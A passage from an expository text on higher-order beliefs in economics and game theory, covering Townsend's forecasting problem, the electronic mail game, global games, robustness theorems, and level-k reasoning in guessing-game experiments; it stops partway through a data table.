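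These firms don't compete across markets and gain nothing from matching one another. If they could see the shared part of demand directly, they could ignore what firms elsewhere believe. They need to forecast other firms' forecasts only to interpret prices.

Townsend began with two markets in which only the firms in market 2 can see the other market's price. The price in market 1 depends on demand and on how much capital firms there have, which depends on what those firms believed about demand. Firms in market 2 therefore have to estimate shared demand, the capital in market 1 and the beliefs of the firms there. They can do this with the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates of a fixed list of quantities as new observations arrive.

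Even with this short list, firms can be misled. In one of Townsend's numerical examples, demand in market 1 rises by one unit for a single period, while shared demand stays the same. Firms in market 1 partly mistake the rise for a lasting one and add capital. In the next period demand is back to normal but output is higher, so the price falls to 0.39 below normal. Firms in market 2 can't tell whether the low price reflects weak demand or extra capital. Their estimate of shared demand drops from 0.28 above normal to 0.03 below. Their own capital later falls below normal.

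Now suppose that firms in market 1 can also see market 2's price. They need to estimate what firms in market 2 believe, and this estimate becomes one of their own beliefs. Firms in market 2 are trying to estimate the beliefs of firms in market 1, so they must now estimate that estimate too, which gives firms in market 1 another belief to estimate. Each belief added to one group's list of beliefs to estimate adds another to the other group's list, so neither list is ever complete. The standard Kalman filter does not apply because it needs a finite list.

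A firm could try to avoid the regress by tracking past shocks to demand instead of beliefs, since everyone's beliefs result from those shocks and from errors in what they observed. But the list of past shocks grows every period, and it is infinite if the model has no first period.

Townsend solved this by assuming that everyone learns all the shocks after a few periods, so only the most recent ones are uncertain. He applied this approach to an economy with infinitely many markets, where firms see the average price with some measurement error. He started with a guess about how the average belief responds to each shock, worked out each firm's best forecast given that guess, then averaged the forecasts and used the result as the next guess. Ten rounds were enough for accuracy to eight decimal places.

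The results showed that a mere measurement error in the average price could have large and lasting effects on investment. When adjusting capital was expensive, it made little difference whether firms learned the truth after two periods or twenty.

### The dispute over Townsend's model

Later work suggested that Townsend's problem might not arise in his own model. In *Knowing the Forecasts of Others*, Pearlman and Sargent (2005) solved a version in which firms in different markets end up making the same forecast of shared demand. Each firm therefore knows the others' beliefs and has no higher-order beliefs to estimate. Pearlman and Sargent concluded that the model had too few sources of randomness to keep firms' beliefs different.

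In *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, Chahrour and Jurado (2023) explain when this happens. If firms in all markets pooled their information, each firm's investment would depend only on current and past average demand across the markets, and so would the average price. They show that anyone who knows the history of this average price can work out the history of average demand. A firm that sees the exact average price can therefore do what it would have done with everyone's information. They also prove that no other outcome is possible if all firms follow the same rule. Firms may still know little about output in other markets, but this does not affect their decisions.

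If some markets are noisier than others or respond differently to shared demand, however, firms need an average that gives each price the appropriate weight. In one numerical example, a rise in shared demand reduces demand in market 1, raises it in market 2 and raises it twice as much in market 3. If demand in market 1 rises temporarily for purely local reasons, firms in market 2 with pooled information cut production, because the rise in market 1 might mean that shared demand has fallen. If they see only the simple average of the three prices, they increase production instead, because they take the higher average as a sign that shared demand has probably risen.

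The model in which Townsend described the regress also had measurement error in the average price. Chahrour and Jurado prove that no finite list is enough with this error, at least if all firms follow the same rule. They assume that a finite ARMA process describes how prices respond to shocks, work out the forecasts that firms would then make, and show that these forecasts would lead to different prices. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* has since published the paper as *Revisiting the forecasts of others* (Chahrour and Jurado, 2025).

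Townsend was right about his original model, in which firms observe prices with measurement error. Pearlman and Sargent's result applies to a version in which firms see prices exactly, and it was a mistake to apply it to the original.

An infinite list need not matter much in practice, though. Chahrour and Jurado compared Townsend's model with one in which firms get a noisy reading of shared demand instead of the average price. A finite list is enough in the second model, yet output, prices and forecast errors respond to shocks in almost the same way in both. They rarely found a larger difference with other parameter values, but they warn that this may not be true of other models. The simpler model also can't show how a change in policy would alter what firms learn from prices.

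### Solving the problem without the full list

Townsend's assumption that shocks eventually become public is one of several ways to solve such models. Kristoffer Nimark instead cuts the hierarchy short by assuming, as Chahrour and Jurado describe it, that expectations are common knowledge from some finite order onwards, so only lower orders need tracking. In a matching problem, as the static weights showed, a few orders are enough when *r* is moderate, but not when it is close to 1.

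*Forecasting the Forecasts of Others in the Frequency Domain* (Kasa, 2000) avoids the list. It treats the response of prices to a shock, over all later periods, as one function made up of cycles of different lengths, much as a sound is made up of pitches. We can start with any such function, work out how firms would forecast if prices behaved that way, and then calculate how prices would respond to those forecasts. In equilibrium, the resulting function is the same as the one we started with. This method is convenient when prices do not reveal the underlying shocks, because firms' decisions then depend on a long history of observations, which is awkward to handle one period at a time.

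Kasa also derived an exact solution to Townsend's model, but Chahrour and Jurado show that it is wrong. His derivation assumed that every variable a firm observes adds information, but in equilibrium some are redundant. They also reject Thomas Sargent's 1991 claim that a finite list would be enough if it included firms' past forecasting surprises. Kasa's general approach still works, and their numerical method is a version of it that repeats the calculation on a grid of frequencies until the function stops changing.

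### When actions change what others learn

In the models so far, each firm is too small to affect what others learn, but this is not true of two large competitors. If one cuts its price, it gains customers but also gives its rival evidence about costs and demand. The rival reacts to that evidence, so a sensible firm considers that reaction before cutting its price.

Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, offers a way to solve such games by replacing the hierarchy of beliefs with each player's beliefs about the underlying random shocks, which he calls the *noise state*. He illustrates this with poker. One can describe what each player believes about the order of the shuffled cards, and how that belief depends on the actual order, instead of what each player believes about the other hands, about the others' beliefs, and so on. The higher-order beliefs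 then follow from this description.

The static matching game was a simple case of this. Each higher order of expectation multiplied the weight on the private signal by the same fraction, so an agent could calculate any order from its two signals and that fraction, without storing the orders separately.

In Babichenko's model, shocks arrive continuously, so the noise state is a set of beliefs about the whole history of shocks. This is still an infinite amount of information, and the method does not contradict Chahrour and Jurado's proof. But the noise state is easier to approximate, because one can divide time into short steps instead of ignoring the higher orders of belief. The paper's examples use 40 steps.

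The solution is a set of functions describing how beliefs and actions respond to each shock. These functions must be consistent with one another because players' actions affect the signals from which they form beliefs. Babichenko proves that any consistent set in which actions respond linearly to these beliefs is a Nash equilibrium, even if players can use non-linear strategies.

#### The value of shifting a rival's beliefs

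The main example has two players who push a quantity *X* up or down while random shocks also move it. Player 1 wants *X* to be near 1, and player 2 wants it near −1. At each moment, their costs are

(*X* − 1)² + *cD*₁² and (*X* + 1)² + *cD*₂²

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are their efforts and *c* is the cost of effort. Neither sees *X* directly, but each gets a continuous private signal of it.

If player 1 pushes a little harder than player 2 expects, *X* rises and player 2's signal changes. Player 2 doesn't know about the extra push, so it attributes the change to random shocks. It revises its beliefs and adjusts its effort, which moves *X* again. Player 1 has to weigh this reaction along with the direct benefits and drawbacks of pushing harder.

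Babichenko calls the value of this effect the *information wedge*. This extra term in the equation for a player's best action measures how much the player gains or loses by slightly shifting its rival's beliefs. It includes both what the rival learns immediately and how the rival reinterprets earlier shocks. The wedge is zero if a player's actions don't affect the rival's signals.

Because of the wedge, more precise signals change how players respond to their estimates, as well as how much they know. Even the players' average effort varies with signal precision. In many standard control problems, by contrast, one can work out the best estimate and the best response to it separately, and the response stays the same when signals become more precise.

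#### Pooling and concentrating information

Babichenko then compared private signals with a pooled signal that both players see and that is as precise as the two private ones combined. Pooling reduced both players' losses when their goals were opposed. It also helped when he gave them the same target of 0, but the gain was only about a tenth as large.

Players with the same target gain from pooling because they can estimate *X* better. This improvement is the same whatever the targets are, so Babichenko attributes the rest of the gain under opposed goals to a drop in wasteful manipulation of beliefs. Opponents gain more from sharing information than partners do. The factor of ten comes from numerical solutions with particular parameter values and may be quite different in other games.

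In another example, a fixed amount of signal precision is divided between the two opponents, and effort costs player 1 only a quarter as much as player 2. Total costs were lowest when player 1 got all the precision, rather than when it was split evenly. This moved *X* closer to player 1's target, which is bad for player 2, but both players had lower costs overall because they wasted much less effort working against each other. Giving all the precision to player 2 was the worst option, because player 1, whose effort cost less, pushed hard against a well-informed opponent.

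Babichenko calls this *information starvation*. He compares it to Schelling's idea that a player can benefit from having fewer options. A player who knows little about *X* can't respond to every movement in it, which makes a costly contest less likely to escalate.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that *X* responds linearly to the players' efforts, costs are quadratic, and all shocks and signal errors are normally distributed. Babichenko expects the general idea to apply more widely, but the explicit solution needs beliefs that stay normally distributed and update linearly. The precision of each player's signal is also fixed before play begins, so players cannot decide during the game to pay more attention or to reveal what they know. And a linear response can't describe an all-or-nothing choice such as joining a project.

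## How small doubts about others' beliefs can block joint action

In an all-or-nothing choice like the joining example, a slight doubt can keep an agent out, and a partner who foresees this will stay out too. Even a doubt that looks too remote to matter can spread as agents reason about one another, until nobody acts.

### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists call this difficulty the *coordinated attack problem*. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two divisions of an army on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The divisions will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

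Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, and B won't attack without the message, so A waits for an acknowledgement. B sends one, and it arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived and knows that A won't attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. However many messages get through, the general who sent the last one can't be sure that it arrived.

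No plan can guarantee a joint attack if messages can be lost. Suppose some plan did, and consider the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work with one fewer. The same argument removes every message in turn, until B would have to attack without ever having heard of the plan.

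Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows A's plan, and after the second, A knows that B knows it. The messy diners in the earlier puzzle needed only as many levels as there were messy faces, but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which no finite number of levels provides.

Halpern and Moses prove that agents cannot gain common knowledge by exchanging messages that might not arrive, even if they all do. Strictly speaking, then, the machines in a practical computer network can never have common knowledge of anything they learn from one another's messages. Networks still work because most tasks don't require common knowledge. It may be enough that all the machines act eventually, or within a fixed time of one another. Machines can also sometimes treat a fact as common knowledge when it is not, as long as they never encounter anything that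 contradicts the assumption.

The generals insist on certainty, but most people would accept a small risk of acting alone, so a reliable messenger might seem good enough for them.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that it may not be. His players accept risks and choose the action with the highest average payoff. The version below uses round numbers for the payoffs and takes its names and probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

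Lizzi and Joanna each choose a safe or a risky option. The right choice depends on which of two states the world is in:

| | Both choose safe | Both choose risky | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** (probability 0.51) | 10 each | 0 each | safe gets 0, risky loses 20 |
| **State 2** (probability 0.49) | 0 each | 10 each | safe gets 0, risky loses 20 |

Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent and makes her choice.

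We can work out what they do by starting from the lowest counts.

- **Lizzi's count is 0.** She knows that it is state 1, where the risky option can only lose money or break even. She plays safe.
- **Joanna's count is 0.** Either it is state 1, which had probability 0.51, or it is state 2 and the first message got lost, which had probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. State 1 is therefore 99% likely, and Lizzi plays safe there. Joanna plays safe too.
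- **Lizzi's count is 1.** She knows that it is state 2, but has had no reply. Either her message got lost (0.01), or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, with probability 0.5025, and in that case Joanna's count is 0 and she plays safe. The risky option is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −5, to Lizzi. She plays safe and gets 0.
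- **Joanna's count is 1.** She received a message and replied, but heard nothing more. With probability 0.5025 her reply got lost, which leaves Lizzi's count at 1, where Lizzi plays safe. Joanna plays safe as well.

The same calculation works at every higher count. After fifty confirmations each, both know that it is state 2, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet they still play safe and earn nothing. Over both states they average 5.1 each, when they could average 10 with common knowledge of the state.

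A more reliable network would not help. If each message is lost with probability ε, a player who has had no reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to her own message having been lost, rather than the reply. This probability is above one half however small ε is.

Whether coordination breaks down depends on the size of the possible loss. With a loss of 20 and a gain of 10, the risky option is worthwhile only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to choose it. If the loss were 5, a probability of one third would be enough. Lizzi could then take the risk after her first message, and there would be an equilibrium in which both players choose the risky option as soon as they know that it is state 2. Coordination breaks down only if each player needs to be about one half or more confident that the other will choose the risky option. It would also break down in the joining example, where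 an agent needs a confidence of 0.6.

#### Why confirmations do harm

Suppose instead that Lizzi's computer sends a single message and Joanna's computer never replies. In state 2, Lizzi is 99% sure that Joanna received it. If Joanna chooses the risky option when she receives the message, Lizzi's expected payoff from choosing it too is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Both players can therefore choose the risky option in state 2, although they know much less about each other's knowledge than they did after fifty confirmations. With the confirmations, each player knows more, but she also thinks it more likely than not that she is one step ahead of the other.

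In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of informing one who then tells the other. The players can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. With the payoffs above and independent failures, a player who hears from the mediator can take the risk if the failure rate is below one third.

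Coordination can also fail under protocols less odd than the one in the original result. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may also fail when players choose whether to communicate.

### How much shared belief is enough

Neither the single message nor the long exchange creates common knowledge, but only the long exchange prevents coordination. Counting levels of knowledge doesn't explain this difference, since the long exchange produces more of them. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) provides a better measure.

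An agent *p-believes* a claim if it gives the claim a probability of at least *p*. A claim is *common p-belief* if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end. When *p* is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

Common *p*-belief can be established without checking the endless list of beliefs about beliefs. An event is *p-evident* if everyone *p*-believes it whenever it happens. A loud announcement in a quiet room is an example, because everyone there can be nearly sure that the others heard it. A fact is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has happened and everyone *p*-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

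If the message arrives in the single-message version, Joanna is certain that it arrived and Lizzi is 99% sure, so its arrival is a 0.99-evident event. Both also know that the state is 2, so this fact is common 0.99-belief.

No such event exists when the computers keep confirming. "Both counts are at least ten" fails because one player, if her count is exactly ten, thinks it more likely than not that the other's count is below ten. The same problem arises if the cut-off is fifty. State 2 is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.4975, and the players needed a *p* of two thirds.

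Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, states exactly how this limits behaviour. Suppose each of two players will take a risk only if the probability that the other will too is at least *q*, and that in some circumstances a player would rather play safe whatever the other does. There is an equilibrium in which each player takes the risk whenever they assign a probability of at least *q* to there being common *q*-belief that neither is in those circumstances. A player who reasons the game through never takes the risk otherwise. How close the players must come to common knowledge therefore depends on what they stand to lose by acting alone. They need common 2/3-belief in the electronic mail game and common 0.6-belief in the joining example.

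#### Where doubt stops spreading

If *q* is below one half, a rare problem can spoil coordination only rarely. Stephen Morris and Atsushi Kajii proved this for two players whose probabilities come from one joint distribution, as in Harsanyi's main model. Suppose each player knows whether it has its own reason to play safe, and the chance that at least one of them does is δ. It is then common *q*-belief that neither does with probability at least

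1 − δ(1 − *q*)/(1 − 2*q*)

If δ is 1%, this guarantee is 98% when *q* is one third and 94.5% when *q* is 0.45. It weakens as *q* approaches one half. Above one half there is no guarantee, and a problem that almost never occurs can stop both players from ever taking the risk.

Morris constructs an extreme case in which two players get 9 each if both take a risk, and a player who takes it alone loses 10. Each player therefore needs the other to take the risk with a probability of at least 10/19, or about 0.53. One player has a reason to play safe, but only after receiving one very rare signal. Neither player ever takes the risk, even though each is almost always at least 99.9% sure that this reason is absent, at least 99.9% sure that the other is that sure, and so on without end.

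This is possible because the endless list requires agents to believe each statement separately. A person can be 90% sure of each of ten claims and still doubt that all ten are true. Common *p*-belief is more demanding because at each step an agent must believe that *both* agents believe the previous statement.

The example gives little reason to worry about ordinary life. For a gap as wide as 99.9% against 50.1%, the construction has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ possible states, which Morris considers a very loose upper limit on the number needed. With few possible states, players who reach a very high level in the separate statements must also have common belief at a fairly high level.

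His other warning, that better information can reduce common belief, seems more relevant in practice. Suppose two people know only that a problem has a 1% chance of occurring. It is then common 0.99-belief that there is no problem. If each receives a detailed private report, both may learn for certain that there is no problem but lose that common belief, because neither knows exactly what the other's report contained.

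### Investing when others may hold back

The electronic mail game needs an unusual exchange of messages, but Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that small errors in what agents observe have the same effect. Their model, called a *global game*, includes a wide range of possible circumstances, some so good or so bad that an agent can ignore what the others do.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give a version with a very large number of investors. Investing pays

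θ − 1 + ℓ

where θ measures how good conditions are and ℓ is the share of agents who invest. Not investing pays 0.

If everyone knew θ, they would all invest when it was above 1, because investing would pay even for an agent who did it alone. None would invest when it was below 0, because investing would lose money even if everyone did it. Between 0 and 1, "all invest" and "none invest" would both be equilibria. At θ = 0.4, for instance, an agent who invests gains 0.4 if everyone else does too, but loses 0.6 if no one else does.

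Now suppose that each agent sees only a private signal *x*, which is θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before the signal arrives, all values of θ seem equally likely (a *diffuse prior*), so an agent's best estimate of θ is *x*.

Agents with signals below 0 won't invest, because they expect a loss even if everyone else does. Let σ be 0.1 and consider an agent with a signal of 0.1, who needs at least 90% of the others to invest. It expects 24% of the others to have signals below 0, so it stays out. Because such agents stay out, those with slightly higher signals have reason to stay out too. The same process runs downwards from the top, where agents with signals above 1 invest whatever the others do.

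| Round of reasoning | Nobody invests with a signal below | Everybody invests with a signal above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To find the limit, suppose that the others invest only if their signals exceed a cutoff *k*. An agent with signal *x* knows that another agent's signal differs from its own because of two independent errors, so it thinks of that signal as normally distributed around *x* with standard deviation √2σ. The share of agents it expects to stay out is the probability that such a signal falls below *k*. Its expected payoff from investing is therefore

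*x* − Φ((*k* − *x*)/(√2σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In equilibrium, an agent whose signal is exactly *k* must be indifferent. Setting *x* = *k* gives *k* − Φ(0) = *k* − ½, and this is zero only at *k* = ½.

The cutoff does not depend on σ. More accurate signals make each round of reasoning rule out less, so more rounds are needed to approach the same cutoff. With σ = 0.001, the second round reaches only 0.004, and it takes hundreds of rounds to get close to one half.

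When θ is between 0 and ½, a small amount of noise therefore eliminates the good outcome. If θ is 0.4 and σ is 0.01, practically everyone has a signal between 0.36 and 0.44 and knows that investing together would pay about 0.4 each. Yet almost nobody invests, so almost everyone gets 0.

#### Why the marginal agent treats every share as equally likely

The agent at the cutoff invests if the others' signals are mostly higher than its own, so it needs to know how its signal ranks among everyone's. With a diffuse prior, it can't infer that rank from the signal. The error in its signal may be unusually high, so that most others have lower signals, or unusually low, so that most have higher ones.

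We can check this with a short calculation. If the true state is θ, the share of agents with signals above *x* is 1 − Φ((*x* − θ)/σ). This share is below *z* whenever θ is less than *x* − σΦ⁻¹(1 − *z*). An agent with signal *x* thinks that θ is normally distributed around *x* with standard deviation σ, so it thinks the share is below *z* with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − *z*)), which equals *z*. The agent therefore gives a 10% chance to a share below 10%, a 50% chance to a share below 50%, and so on, which means it considers all shares equally likely.

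Reducing σ makes agents more certain about θ but no more certain about how their signals rank against others'. If θ is one standard deviation above an agent's signal, 84% of the other agents have higher signals, whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.001.

This also gives agents a much easier way to find the right action. They can estimate θ, suppose that ℓ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. The average ℓ is then one half, so the expected payoff from investing is *x* − ½, and the cutoff is ½ again. For agents away from the cutoff, this belief about ℓ is wrong, but it still leads to the equilibrium action. Morris and Shin point out that this partly reconciles Harsanyi with Kadane and Larkey, who thought players only needed some opinion about what others would do. A player who holds this simple opinion acts as though it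 had worked through the whole hierarchy of beliefs.

Suppose investing pays θ − *c*(1 − ℓ), so that *c* is the cost of being the only investor. The rule then gives a cutoff of *c*/2. Joint investment pays whenever θ is above 0, so investors miss the opportunities where θ is between 0 and *c*/2, and this range grows in proportion to *c*.

#### What the result depends on

The incentive to invest must rise with both θ and the share who invest, and each action must be the best choice at some values of θ whatever the others do, though those values can be very unlikely. If agents have prior information about θ, the result still holds approximately as long as their private signals are accurate enough that the prior matters little.

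When public information is precise, agents can use it to predict one another, so several equilibria may become possible again. A market price can have this effect even if nobody makes an announcement.

Agents who can talk may also do better. In a two-player version, Morris and Shin describe an equilibrium in which both players truthfully report their signals and invest whenever doing so is efficient. This equilibrium holds if a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's investment. A player who did gain would have a reason to exaggerate, and the other would have a reason to doubt the report.

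Joint action also depends on whether agents know how good their information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) distinguishes signals of low quality from signals of unclear quality. Unclear quality leads more agents to choose the option with a constant payoff, which in the investment game means staying out. Whether this is harmful depends on which option has the constant payoff. In the paper's applications, news of more ambiguous quality triggers a crisis in which lenders refuse to renew loans, while news of less ambiguous quality triggers a currency crisis.

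### How much can very remote beliefs matter?

Noise in a global game favours staying out whenever θ is between 0 and ½, but other small departures from common knowledge can favour joining. For example, agent A may think a project is good, think that B thinks so, and so on through fifty orders of belief. The agent at the fifty-first step exists only in this chain of beliefs. If that agent is sure that joining is best whatever anyone else does, it joins. An agent that is sure of facing it then joins too, and so on back to A.

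If the only change is that the last imaginary agent is sure the project is bad, that agent stays out, and so does every agent back to A. The two versions of A have the same beliefs up to the fiftieth order but make opposite choices.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) prove a general result of this kind in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. An action is *rationalizable* if it remains after we repeatedly discard actions that are not a best response to anything the others might still do. Coordination games usually have several rationalizable actions. Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any one of them, a slight change in the agent's beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one. The change must be small at low orders of belief but can be large at very high orders, which are long chains of beliefs about others' beliefs. Further small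 changes don't alter the new outcome.

Economists often choose among equilibria by adding a criterion, such as selecting the one that gives everyone the highest payoff. According to this theorem, the extra predictions from such a criterion are not robust to small mistakes about what agents believe. Only predictions that hold for every rationalizable action are robust. The global-game cutoff of ½ therefore depends on the model's assumption that agents observe the same quantity with small independent errors.

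The theorem assumes that the possible payoffs and beliefs are sufficiently rich. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, explains that this essentially means dropping every assumption that some feature of the payoffs is common knowledge, which he considers needlessly demanding in many settings. For example, if two firms both know, and know that they both know, that no firm would ever sell at a loss whatever its rivals do, then chains of belief that end in a firm willing to sell at a loss are irrelevant. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, also objects that the theorem assumes agents have no information about payoffs, which is often unnatural, and works out which predictions are robust when they have some.

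But relaxing the richness assumption doesn't always remove the problem. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz drop this assumption for games in which agents choose from a continuous range of actions and each has a single best action for any given belief. They describe which actions an agent could take in equilibrium if only its higher-order beliefs changed. The size of that set depends on the game.

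*Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, also by Weinstein and Yildiz in 2007, gives a condition under which high-order beliefs hardly matter, called *global stability under uncertainty*. When it holds, the largest change in equilibrium actions that beliefs above order *k* can cause shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. An analyst can then predict behaviour to any desired accuracy from a finite number of orders of belief.

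In the matching game with bounded actions, the orders of belief above the *k*-th together have weight *r*ᵏ. If *r* is 0.8 and expectations can differ by at most 100, changing every belief above the tenth order moves an agent's action by at most 11, and changing every belief above the twentieth moves it by at most about 1. The effect of a belief shrinks with each order because each agent responds only partly to what it expects from the others. In the chain that ended with an imaginary agent, each agent copied the next one completely, so the effect did not shrink.

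The two results therefore apply to different situations. When responses are weak, only one action survives, so there is no choice for small changes in belief to settle. Such changes can be decisive when several actions survive, as in an all-or-nothing choice where acting alone leaves an agent worse off than not acting. Even then, the theorem shows only that suitable beliefs exist. It gives no reason to think that real agents hold them, and few people have any opinion at the fifty-first order.

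### What people do in experiments

People do seem to treat common knowledge differently from private or shared knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) asked participants to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. In some conditions, a messenger told participants about the payoffs, and sometimes also told them that their partner knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to everyone. More participants chose to work together after hearing the loudspeaker than after hearing from a messenger.

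The direction of the effect fits the theory. But working alone is still an equilibrium even when the payoffs are common knowledge, so the loudspeaker presumably also changed what participants expected their partners to do.

Tests of global games show a smaller effect. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had groups of 15 choose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid *Y* if enough of the group chose it. The computer drew *Y* at random between 10 and 90, and the higher *Y* was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In some sessions everyone saw *Y*, while in others each participant saw only a private number within 10 of it.

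Behaviour differed only a little between these two kinds of session, though it should have differed greatly if the exact state of knowledge were decisive. In both, groups settled on a cutoff and took the risk above it. The cutoffs were closer to the global-game solution with private hints. Participants who all saw *Y* took the risk somewhat more often and so came closer to the outcome that pays everyone most. Outcomes were about as predictable in both kinds of session, although the theory allows several equilibria when everyone knows *Y*. Changes in the payoffs moved the cutoffs in the direction the global-game solution predicts.

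*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites later experiments, from 2009 and 2014, as strong support for the global-game approach. The results in *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games* (Szkup and Trevino, 2020) are less favourable. When the experimenters varied the precision of participants' private signals, cutoffs moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. With very precise signals, participants came close to the efficient outcome, investing in many cases where, according to the theory, doubt should stop them.

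Szkup and Trevino also asked participants what they expected others to do. People with precise signals were too optimistic about others' willingness to invest, and people with imprecise signals were too pessimistic. They seem to have carried their confidence about the state over to their forecasts of other people. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of treating every share of investors as equally likely, because people following that rule would have no reason to be more optimistic when their signals are more precise.

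Limited reasoning may also be part of the explanation. In Cornand and Heinemann's matching experiment, most groups behaved as if their members reasoned through at most two steps. With very precise signals, a few steps rule out almost nothing. At σ = 0.001, five rounds of the reasoning above show only that agents with signals below about 0.014 should stay out, so agents with higher signals can still be optimistic. Similarly, a player in the electronic mail game who follows the induction for only two or three steps will see no reason to play safe after a dozen confirmations. If both players stop that early, they will both take the risk and get 10 each.

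## What happens when agents reason to different depths

If only one player in the electronic mail game stops reasoning early, she takes the risk alone and loses 20. Stopping early therefore helps only if the other player does too, so each player must also forecast how far the other will reason.

### Two models of limited reasoning

In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 agent picks at random or takes whatever option stands out, without thinking about the other agents. A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response to that. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

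In this model, if most people reason only a little, the agents who reason furthest have the most mistaken beliefs about everyone else. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposes an alternative. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, an agent that takes *k* steps of reasoning knows the relative proportions of agents that take 0 to *k* − 1 steps, but still wrongly assumes that nobody else takes *k* or more.

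Each extra step puts more strain on working memory, so Camerer and his co-authors assumed that fewer and fewer people take the next one. They used a Poisson distribution, in which the share of agents taking *k* steps is

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τᵏ/*k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, 22% of agents take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A two-step thinker considers only the first two groups, so it believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one.

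### The guessing game

The usual test of these models is a numerical version of Keynes's newspaper competition. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average.

The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. The target can't be above 66.7, so no sensible player guesses higher than that. If nobody does, the target can't be above 44.4, and if everyone realises this, it can't be above 29.6. The limit keeps falling towards 0.

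Level-k reasoning starts from 50, the average of random guesses, and multiplies by two-thirds at each step. Cognitive-hierarchy guesses fall more slowly because deeper thinkers account for players at every shallower level, not only the level just below their own.

| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
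| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

In a population that follows the last column, the average guess is 33.5 and the target is 22.3. The deepest thinkers guess almost exactly that number. A level-10 player would guess 0.9 and lose.

#### Why zero loses against people

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 per round. The average guess in the first round was 36.7, which puts the target at 24.5. Nobody guessed 0. With that target, a guess of 0 would have lost to every guess from 1 to 48, while the level-2 guess of 22.2 would have missed by only 2.3.

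A guess of 0 beats a guess of 22.2 only if the average is below 16.7. If the players who don't guess 0 average 36.7, more than half the group has to guess 0 to bring the average that low. A player who has worked out the equilibrium therefore still has to forecast how many others have worked it out and will act on it.

Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was half the average. In both versions, almost half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and only 6% to 10% corresponded to three or more steps. Between 25% and 30% of players chose a number in the level-2 range, which contained the best guess both times, so reasoning further would not have helped.

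Each group played four rounds and saw everyone's guesses after each one. In the two-thirds version, the median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that people had learned to reason more deeply. They mostly started from a lower number and then reasoned about as far as before. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every later round.

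#### Different groups, different targets

Camerer and his co-authors estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a median of 1.61. The estimate varied considerably between groups, as these examples from the two-thirds version show.

| Group | Average guess | Target | Nearest level-k guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 25.3 | Level 2 | 1.0 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 21.7 | Level 2 | 1.6 |
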